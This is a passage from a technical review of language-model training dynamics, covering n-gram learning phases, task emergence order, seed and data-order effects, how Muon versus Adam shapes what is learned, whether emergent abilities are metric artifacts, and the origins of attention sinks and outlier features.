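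The study compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which are based only on the n − 1 words before the predicted word. A unigram probability (n = 1) is the word's overall frequency, so "the" has a high probability everywhere. A bigram probability (n = 2) also depends on the previous word, so "York" has a high probability after "New". The test used more than 100,000 words in sentences absent from the training data.

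Every model's predictions moved first towards unigram probabilities, then towards bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As each longer n-gram gained influence, the shorter ones lost it. Michaelov and colleagues describe three phases: the influence of word frequency rises, then it falls while the influence of 5-grams rises, and finally both level off.

A word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained much of the variance in the probabilities that models gave to words. The share explained peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, when word frequency had its greatest influence and the model had learned little beyond it. The share then dropped sharply, to not much more than 50% in the largest models.

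The agreement between architectures also calls for caution, because word frequency could explain much of it. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. If word frequency alone explained 95% of the variance in each of two models' predictions, those predictions would have a correlation of at least 0.90 whatever else the models had learned. The agreement lasted until the runs ended at step 4,000, so frequency probably does not account for all of it. Still, the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

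The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained only a quarter as many tokens, so the timing differed whether measured in steps or tokens.

### When tasks become solvable

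Averages over thousands of words can hide differences between skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues therefore tracked 91 separate tasks in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge in a stable order across models, and that combined skills emerge after the simple skills they use.

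The paper tested transformers of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. It describes nine models, but its main comparison includes a tenth, which gives 45 pairs. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeds 80%. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged first, followed by changing letter case, word forms, translation, and many harder tasks.

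Liu and colleagues compared the orders with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation over the 45 pairs was 0.81. The table compares this result with those for four other definitions of emergence, which they applied to 36 pairs.

| A task emerges when accuracy first | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
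| exceeds 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| exceeds 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| reaches 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds, because a model whose best score on a task is 10% would otherwise count as having acquired the skill at 8%. But with fixed thresholds, all the tasks that a model never masters tie for last place in its order, and most combinations that involved reversing a word stayed at zero throughout training. When two models both fail these tasks, the tasks rank last in both orders even though neither model learned them. The high correlations therefore partly reflect which tasks are hard for both models.

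If the ranks came from a bivariate normal distribution with no ties, two models with a correlation of 0.81 would still disagree about the order of roughly one pair of tasks in five. At a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree about roughly one pair in three.

In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. On its own, that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined tasks use single words, so it may have been harder than the combined tasks.

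Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations had similar learning curves. They predicted the accuracy curve of each combined task from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar representations. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks' curves, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so the simple tasks alone do not fully determine when a model learns to combine them.

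### Changing only the seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measures how much runs of one recipe differ. It adds 45 new Pythia models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size were trained on the same corpus with the same settings and differed only in seed.

The runs developed on a similar timetable. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, roughly when induction heads form in these models. From then until about step 10,000, information about grammar and meaning became easier to read from the internal features. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in the loss.

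Runs with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa rose to about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 as the models improved, and stayed there. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

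Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights by fitting a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states based on summary statistics such as the weight norm. All runs except the two outliers passed through their states without returning to an earlier one, and the transitions mostly came at similar steps. Some of these shared phases may come from the learning rate schedule, which was the same in every run. One measure of how fast the internal features were changing peaked at about step 2,000, near the end of warmup, and then declined along with the learning rate.

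### Changing the order of the data

If models learn skills in the same order, the order of their training data could be the cause, but most training runs shuffle the data. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) divided the Pythia corpus into passages of 2,048 tokens and sorted them by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. They then trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in each of these orders and in random order.

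Elgaar and Amiri fitted one five-state model to the weight statistics of all the 14-million-parameter runs. The runs went through the same sequence of states under every data order, but the time spent in each state differed. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that reordering the data changes which data a network trains on during each phase without creating new phases.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the states summarize the model's weights rather than its skills. Two models could pass through the same five states while learning individual skills in different orders. Every run again used the same learning rate schedule, and five states may be too few to capture a small extra phase.

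Data order affected which skills the models had at the end of training. On a test of English grammar, sorting the training data by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, though not in the largest of these models. Reversing that order removed much of the gain. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

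These differences may not come from linguistic difficulty. Sorting by word frequency also changed the order of topics, moving computer code and technical discussions to the beginning and general web pages to the end. The small models trained in random order also got worse late in training, which would make any sorted order look better.

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, tested whether an order found in a small model helps a large one. Their controller gives the most training data to whichever skill is furthest below its target. They recorded its choices for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and replayed them for a 12-billion-parameter one. On simple reasoning exercises, the large model reached all its targets with 39% fewer tokens in total over eight runs than when it trained equally on every skill. The mean reduction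 per run was 31%, with a wide 95% interval of 5% to 51%.

In a separate test on academic subjects, reversing the recorded order preserved only 6% of the benefit, and keeping the overall proportions but dropping the order preserved 10%. A useful order of practice therefore carried over between models that differed 170-fold in size, although both belonged to the same family. That order may differ from the one in which skills emerge in ordinary training.

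### What the studies left unchanged

None of these studies varied the optimizer. Pythia, OLMo and the LLM360 models were all trained with Adam or AdamW, and Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's optimizer for every data order. We therefore can't conclude from the agreement between these models that a model trained with Muon would learn skills in the same order.

The studies also varied the data less than it appears, because some of their corpora are similar. Michaelov and colleagues used OpenWebText and the Pile, but the Pile contains OpenWebText2, which was built in much the same way as OpenWebText. Their results barely changed when they took the n-gram counts from the corpus a model had not trained on, so the two corpora must have similar word and phrase statistics. LLM360's Crystal is a partial exception because its training data includes much more code, yet it learned skills in an order that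 correlated at 0.87 with that of its sibling Amber. All the models were also trained to predict the next token, which Michaelov and colleagues think may be the decisive cause of the shared phases.

### Why the optimizer could change the order

A two-layer linear network shows how the optimizer could matter. Its output for an input x is VUx, where U and V are weight matrices. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network has to reproduce a matrix that relates inputs to outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns, each with a strength σ. In data about animals, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

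Let u and v be the weights that the two layers give to one pattern. The network has then learned the pattern to a strength of s = uv, and the pattern adds ½(σ − uv)² to the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

du/dt = v(σ − uv)

dv/dt = u(σ − uv)

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal. Then s = u², and

ds/dt = 2u · du/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2σ, so the model learns strong patterns much sooner. If two patterns of strength 4 and 1 both start at s = 0.001, the stronger one reaches 90% of its final value at time 1.3. By then the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final value, and it doesn't reach 90% until time 4.6.

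An idealized Muon update sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to 1. The factors that depended on σ disappear, and both weights grow at the same constant rate until the pattern is complete:

du/dt = dv/dt = 1 while uv < σ

Starting from almost zero, √s now grows at a constant rate, so s = t² until it reaches σ. The network finishes learning the pattern of strength 1 first, at time 1, because s has a smaller value to reach. By then it has learned a quarter of the pattern of strength 4, which it finishes at time 2.

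*To Use or not to Use Muon* proves both results, drawing on earlier work by Saxe and colleagues and by Vasudeva and colleagues. The proofs assume tiny starting weights that already line up with the patterns, training on the full dataset, and exact orthogonalization without momentum. The paper calls gradient descent's step-by-step learning a simplicity bias because the network passes through simpler solutions before reaching the full one. A similar result holds for a simplified attention layer, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and the idealized Muon learns all the heads together.

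### What learning everything at once does to generalization

The same researchers tested the idea in three small experiments. In the first, they trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added a bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct digit. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer and still relied on it more than the pixel at the end of training, while those trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more.

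Whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the data. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and SGD did worse than Muon on images without the pixel. Learning strong patterns first helps when the strong pattern is the one that generalizes. Learning features together can help in other cases, as when Muon gave more robust features in the comparison by Ruan and colleagues.

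The second experiment used a linear network with seven input sources and seven outputs connected through one hidden layer. Each source represented the same four numbers in its own code. The network trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. When trained with SGD, it also produced the right answers for the other 35, so it had learned a representation that the sources shared. When trained with the idealized Muon, it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the others.

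In the third, a two-layer transformer learned to count in steps around a cycle of eight numbers. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the researchers tested it on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it handled the new step nearly as well as the step of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly. Neither extra weight decay nor introducing the steps gradually helped Muon.

In the third experiment, SGD succeeded on a transformer that had no feed-forward layers or normalization and was trained with squared-error loss. When the researchers added feed-forward layers or normalization, or switched to cross-entropy, SGD also failed to learn the unseen step. All three are part of the standard recipe, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the same contrast in language models.

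### How much of the order could Muon change?

These experiments mainly compare Muon with SGD, but a lab that adopts Muon usually switches from AdamW. In the third experiment, Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step. *To Use or not to Use Muon* points out that a common simplification of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, follows the same equations as the idealized Muon in a linear network where each pattern has its own weights. Adam therefore already seems to lack much of gradient descent's simplicity bias.

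Yet the language models trained with Adam or AdamW learned word frequencies before phrases and simple tasks before most combinations. Gradient descent's simplicity bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the order in language models. Two other causes seem more plausible. Any particular five-word phrase appears far less often in the training text than a common word, so a model needs more text to learn it. Some skills also depend on others. For example, a model that cannot form "running" can hardly produce "RUNNING". Both causes would still apply under Muon, which is a reason to expect the same coarse order, but these studies did not test this.

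Muon is more likely to change the order in which models learn skills that don't depend on one another, especially rare skills. *To Use or not to Use Muon* cites experiments by Shuche Wang and colleagues in which models memorized biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies. Models trained with Muon did better than those trained with Adam and learned common and rare facts more evenly. If the same happens in pretraining, models could learn rare facts earlier relative to common ones while still passing through the three n-gram phases. A correlation over 100,000 words would barely change as a result.

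## Are sudden jumps in ability produced by the metric or the seed?

The metric or the seed produces some of the sudden jumps. An all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump, and so can training only one model at each size. Other jumps remain when researchers measure the loss and repeat the training with many seeds. Averages also hide some jumps, which appear only when researchers split the data.

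A "jump" in ability can occur during training or with scale. During training, a single model acquires an ability within a short stretch of steps, as with induction heads. With scale, fully trained models perform at chance up to some size and much better beyond it. Papers call both phase transitions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term for any qualitative shift, even a continuous one.

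Most of the dispute concerns jumps in ability as models are scaled up. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from a loss that falls smoothly with the number of parameters. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. If an answer has K tokens and errors are independent,

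probability that the whole answer is right = p^K

expected number of wrong tokens = K(1 − p)

For a 20-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 0.4 |

A small test set exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 1.2% would get none right about 31% of the time.

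Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the metric produces sudden jumps, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, for example by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

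Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't involve long answers that could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets credit only if the right option has the highest probability. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics.

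### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out real jumps, and their screening method may miss some. It uses an emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the square root of the median squared step between neighboring sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold despite the final jump of 70 points.

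Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and tested their checkpoints on 12 tasks. At equal loss, models of different sizes performed about equally well. On two sets of exam questions and two sets of math problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

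For the exam questions, the average probability of the correct option also began to rise near that loss. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved both before and after the loss fell below the threshold. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. The same effect may partly explain another result of Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

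Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since performance climbed gradually after the threshold. The threshold value of 2.2 depends on their corpus and tokenizer, so it may differ for other models.

More direct evidence of abrupt change during training comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on tasks such as continuing a repeated string. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints.

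A probability can exaggerate a change even though it is continuous. If a token's margin over its rivals rises steadily from −6 to 6, its probability goes from near 0 to near 1, with about 90% of the increase in the middle half of the rise. The loss would fall much more evenly over the first half. The changes inside the model are therefore more persuasive evidence. Between the two checkpoints, some attention heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear previous-token and copying patterns. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint, they recovered most of the gain. After the earliest steps, though, these checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. A change that looks instantaneous may have taken much of that interval.

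### When the outcome depends on the seed

Most plots of ability against size show one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers, differing only in seed, at each of several widths and depths. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed on the longer numbers and one that did well.

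If the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, a researcher who trains one model per size has a 74% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. Another researcher may see the jump at a different size. In the experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

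The metric did not produce the clusters. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems.

However, variation between seeds does not explain every threshold. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. A single series of runs can therefore show a jump well above the size at which the skill first becomes learnable. In a similar experiment on counting, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed on longer sequences.

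The evidence from larger models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds. They then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some still scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs scored around or above chance. The loss at the 10% mixture was also bimodal (p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss had a single peak.

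Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference between the clusters was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored roughly at chance or better with the same 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five passes over the data and the smaller model for two.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 random seeds per setting. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model can also learn the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored 0%, so they applied a rule more consistently, but not always the right one. Averaging over seeds doesn't smooth every jump. When the researchers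 instead varied the share of training sentences that favor the right rule, average accuracy over all seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% once that share reached 10%.

Jumps during training can explain some of the bimodality. In the study by Baherwani and colleagues, ten runs of the same model with different seeds learned to continue the repeated string at widely different steps, and some of the smaller models never learned to. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. If training stops at a fixed step, some small models will have made the jump and others will not, and the share that have made it will rise with model size.

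Seeds still matter in somewhat larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting weights differed. By contrast, three 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across many tasks, though such an average can be stable while individual skills vary.

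None of these experiments compared optimizers, although the optimizer could affect how much results vary between seeds. In experiments by Janati and colleagues, the timing of grokking varied much less between seeds with Muon than with AdamW. If Muon also reduced variation between seeds in language models, the share of successful runs might rise over a smaller range of model sizes, and jumps with scale would look sharper.

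### Jumps hidden in the average

The opposite error is to conclude from a smooth loss curve that the model is learning everything gradually. Examples may improve abruptly but at different times, and one example may depend on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate these effects. It splits the change in the loss on an example x into contributions from different directions in the space of weights:

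change in loss on x ≈ Σ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δw)

The sum runs over directions b, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and Δw is the change in the weights. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped examples whose loss along one direction changed at similar times.

They applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of any group involved a carry, little better than chance, since about half of such sums carry into the hundreds column. When they used POLCA, 97% of the best group involved a carry. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

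The 35.5% figure may be too high because the criterion finds the point where each curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so small late fluctuations can count as breakthroughs. A sharp change along one direction also may not affect what the model can do, because changes along other directions may offset it.

Splitting the data by meaning makes the results easier to interpret. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether Pythia models, with ten seeds per size, chose the right verb form. Average accuracy rose fairly gradually, especially in the smaller models. At first the models nearly always chose "is" over the less common "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun, so accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects right next to the verb and fell sharply on sentences such as "the athlete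 near the bikes is". The accuracy metric may have sharpened both changes, but it can't explain why they went in opposite directions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, took this down to single tokens, in over 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They described the loss on each token of a validation text as a drop of size Δ centered on a learning time τ:

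loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ/(1 + e^(λ(t − τ)))

A larger λ means a steeper drop. The drops had similar shapes, but their learning times varied widely, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later. This spread can make the average loss follow a smooth power law. If every token's loss drops by the same amount, and the share of tokens still to be learned at time t is proportional to t^(−α), then the average loss minus its final value is also proportional to t^(−α). With 1,000 tokens whose losses each drop by 2, a single drop lowers the average by only 0.002.

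The same formula also worked when t was the amount of training data or the size of the model. This does not show that every drop is abrupt, because the formula also fits a slow decline if λ is small.

In Wang and colleagues' examples from three seeds, each token's loss dropped at a similar time in every run, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that the times varied widely. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models diverged and then became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never reconverged.

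### Which jumps survive, and what a claim should report

| Jump | Continuous measure | Other seeds | Split data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, with size | Becomes gradual | Not tested | Not tested |
| Exam questions, with falling loss | Remains in probability and Brier score, though the Brier score also improves before the threshold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adding longer numbers, with size | Two clusters remain | Becomes a mostly gradual rise in the success rate, above a minimum size | Not tested |
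| Continuing a repeated string, during training | Remains in probability | Remains, at different steps | Timing varies slightly between prompts |
| Verb agreement, during training | Not tested | Similar pattern, less stable in small models | Appears only in subsets |
| Loss on single tokens, during training | Remains | Similar timing in the examples shown | Appears only for individual tokens |

Researchers who claim a phase change should specify whether it occurred as a function of training steps, tokens, model size or loss, and how far apart their measurements were. They should report accuracy, the loss on the correct answer, and the number of test questions. If the claim rests on a subset of the data, they should also say whether they chose that subset before they saw its curve.

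When researchers report a jump with scale, they should include several runs at each size and give the share that succeeded separately from the average score of the successful runs. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 runs. For a jump during training, they should report whether the ability lasted, because a run can first cross a threshold thousands of steps before it stays above it.

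*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Such measures exist for grokking, because the generalizing circuit develops while the network still relies on memorization.

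## Which regularities can be traced to one component of the recipe?

Researchers have traced attention sinks to softmax, and outlier coordinates largely to Adam. Each pattern shrinks or vanishes when the component behind it is changed, and model quality drops little or not at all. The edge of stability, in which the curvature of the loss rises to a limit set by the learning rate, persists under other optimizers. But the formula for that limit depends on the optimizer, and researchers still disagree about the right one for Muon.

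### Why softmax produces attention sinks

An attention head gives each position it can see a score s. Softmax turns the scores into weights a, and the head outputs a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors v:

a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

output = a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even at the many positions where the head has nothing useful to contribute. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy when the current token has not occurred before. Giving every position a low score does not reduce the total, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If 1,000 positions all have a score of −10, each still gets 0.1% of the weight, and the head outputs an average over the whole text.

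A sink avoids this. The head puts nearly all its weight on one uninformative position and learns a value vector close to zero there, so it adds almost nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how small that vector has to be. If the sink gets at least a share 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ, then

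length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

With 95% of the weight on the sink, V = 1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.16.

In text generators the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token often gets the highest attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models. Sinks also form on separator tokens in older language models such as BERT, and on background patches in image models. These networks differ in data and training objective, but all use softmax.

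Replacing softmax is a more direct test. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where the model has to act only at a trigger token, a softmax model can reach a low loss only if every other token attends strongly to a sink. One-layer softmax models trained on the task formed such a sink, placing nearly all their attention on the first position. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, were about as accurate and gave the first position almost no weight. Gu and colleagues (2024) similarly found no sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, which does not normalize the weights across positions.

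### Null options and gates

A smaller change keeps softmax but lets the head put weight on nothing. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) traces the idea to Miller, who proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version in which each head learns the size of the added term, e^b:

a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^b + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

In Miller's version b is 0. With 1,000 scores of −10, the weights now add up to 4% instead of 100%.

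*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding the term is equivalent to multiplying the head's ordinary attention weights by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is Z/(Z + e^b), where Z is the ordinary denominator. It is small when the scores are so low that Z is much less than e^b.

A gate can also have its own weights. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid computed from the current position's features. They compared variants of this gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained with AdamW on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is the highest value in the features a layer passes on, averaged over layers.

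| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

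The best gate removed most of the sink and improved perplexity. Its extra parameters do not explain the improvement, because using the same number of parameters for additional attention heads gave a higher perplexity, 5.953. A version of the gate with one number per head did almost as well and added only 1.6 million parameters.

Removing the sink explains at most part of the gain, though. A gate restricted to values above 0.5, which cannot switch a head off, left the sink almost intact but still brought nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate inserts between two matrix multiplications.

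The table also shows that one change reduced very large activations much more than sinks, although the two usually occur together. These activations are single entries, hundreds of times larger than usual, in the features of a few tokens such as the first. The change, a gate on the value vectors, cut the largest activation by 88% but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require such activations. They also write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but their own figures show a reduction of about a third.

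Models with the gate could train at higher learning rates. At 0.008, a 48-layer model without gates diverged, while the gated version trained normally. The gate made little difference on long texts within the trained length of 32,000 tokens, where the two models scored 79.5 and 79.8 on a retrieval benchmark. When the team extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7.

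Some sinks do more than absorb spare attention. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as the do-nothing account predicts. Another group had value vectors of normal length and broadcast the same information to every position. Zeroing the first group's value vectors barely changed the final features, but zeroing the second group's did change them. Gating eliminated the do-nothing sinks but increased the number of broadcasting ones. Adding registers, which are blank tokens, to the input only moved the sinks.

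A gate removes the need for a position to absorb unneeded attention, but a model may still use a shared position to distribute information. The language model results do not rule this out, because measuring attention on the first token would miss a sink that distributes information from elsewhere in the text.

### Outlier coordinates and Adam's axes

Outlier features are a few coordinates of a model's activations that take extreme values on many tokens. They cause problems for quantization, which stores numbers with few bits to save memory. Suppose a vector has 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 30, and each entry must be stored as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. The steps must be about 4.3 wide to reach 30, so every entry of size 1 is rounded to zero.

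The basic transformer design makes no coordinate of the residual stream more important than another. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it through weight matrices. Rotating the vector and applying the opposite rotation to the matrices would leave the model's function unchanged, apart from details of normalization, but would spread an outlier on one coordinate over many.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause of the outliers. They measured outliers by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 225 for the vector in the quantization example. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as the source in their models, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam's separate rescaling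 of each coordinate.

Adam's rescaling makes its first step depend only on the sign of each gradient entry. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of length η along the first axis. Rotating that gradient by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of η(1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Under SGD, both steps have length η. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinate axes, unlike SGD's.

Muon has no preferred axes either. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Muon's update amounts to multiplying the momentum matrix M by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2). If M = UΣVᵀ, the update is UVᵀ. Applying a rotation R to M changes the update to RUVᵀ, which is the original update rotated by R.

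This argument explains how Adam can make the axes special, but not why only a few coordinates become extreme. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether transformers can train without special axes by placing a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that Adam's axes no longer matched those of the stream. The model trained about as well, and its residual stream had no outlier coordinates.

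*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) applied the idea to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The recipe changes three components that treat coordinates separately:

- Muon replaces Adam for the weight matrices.
- The normalization layers learn one scale for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate.
- A learned matrix after the embeddings spreads large values over many coordinates.

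The modified model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,819 for a standard model. With 4-bit quantization, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while an Adam-trained model averaged 26.5. The changes added about 2% overhead to training.

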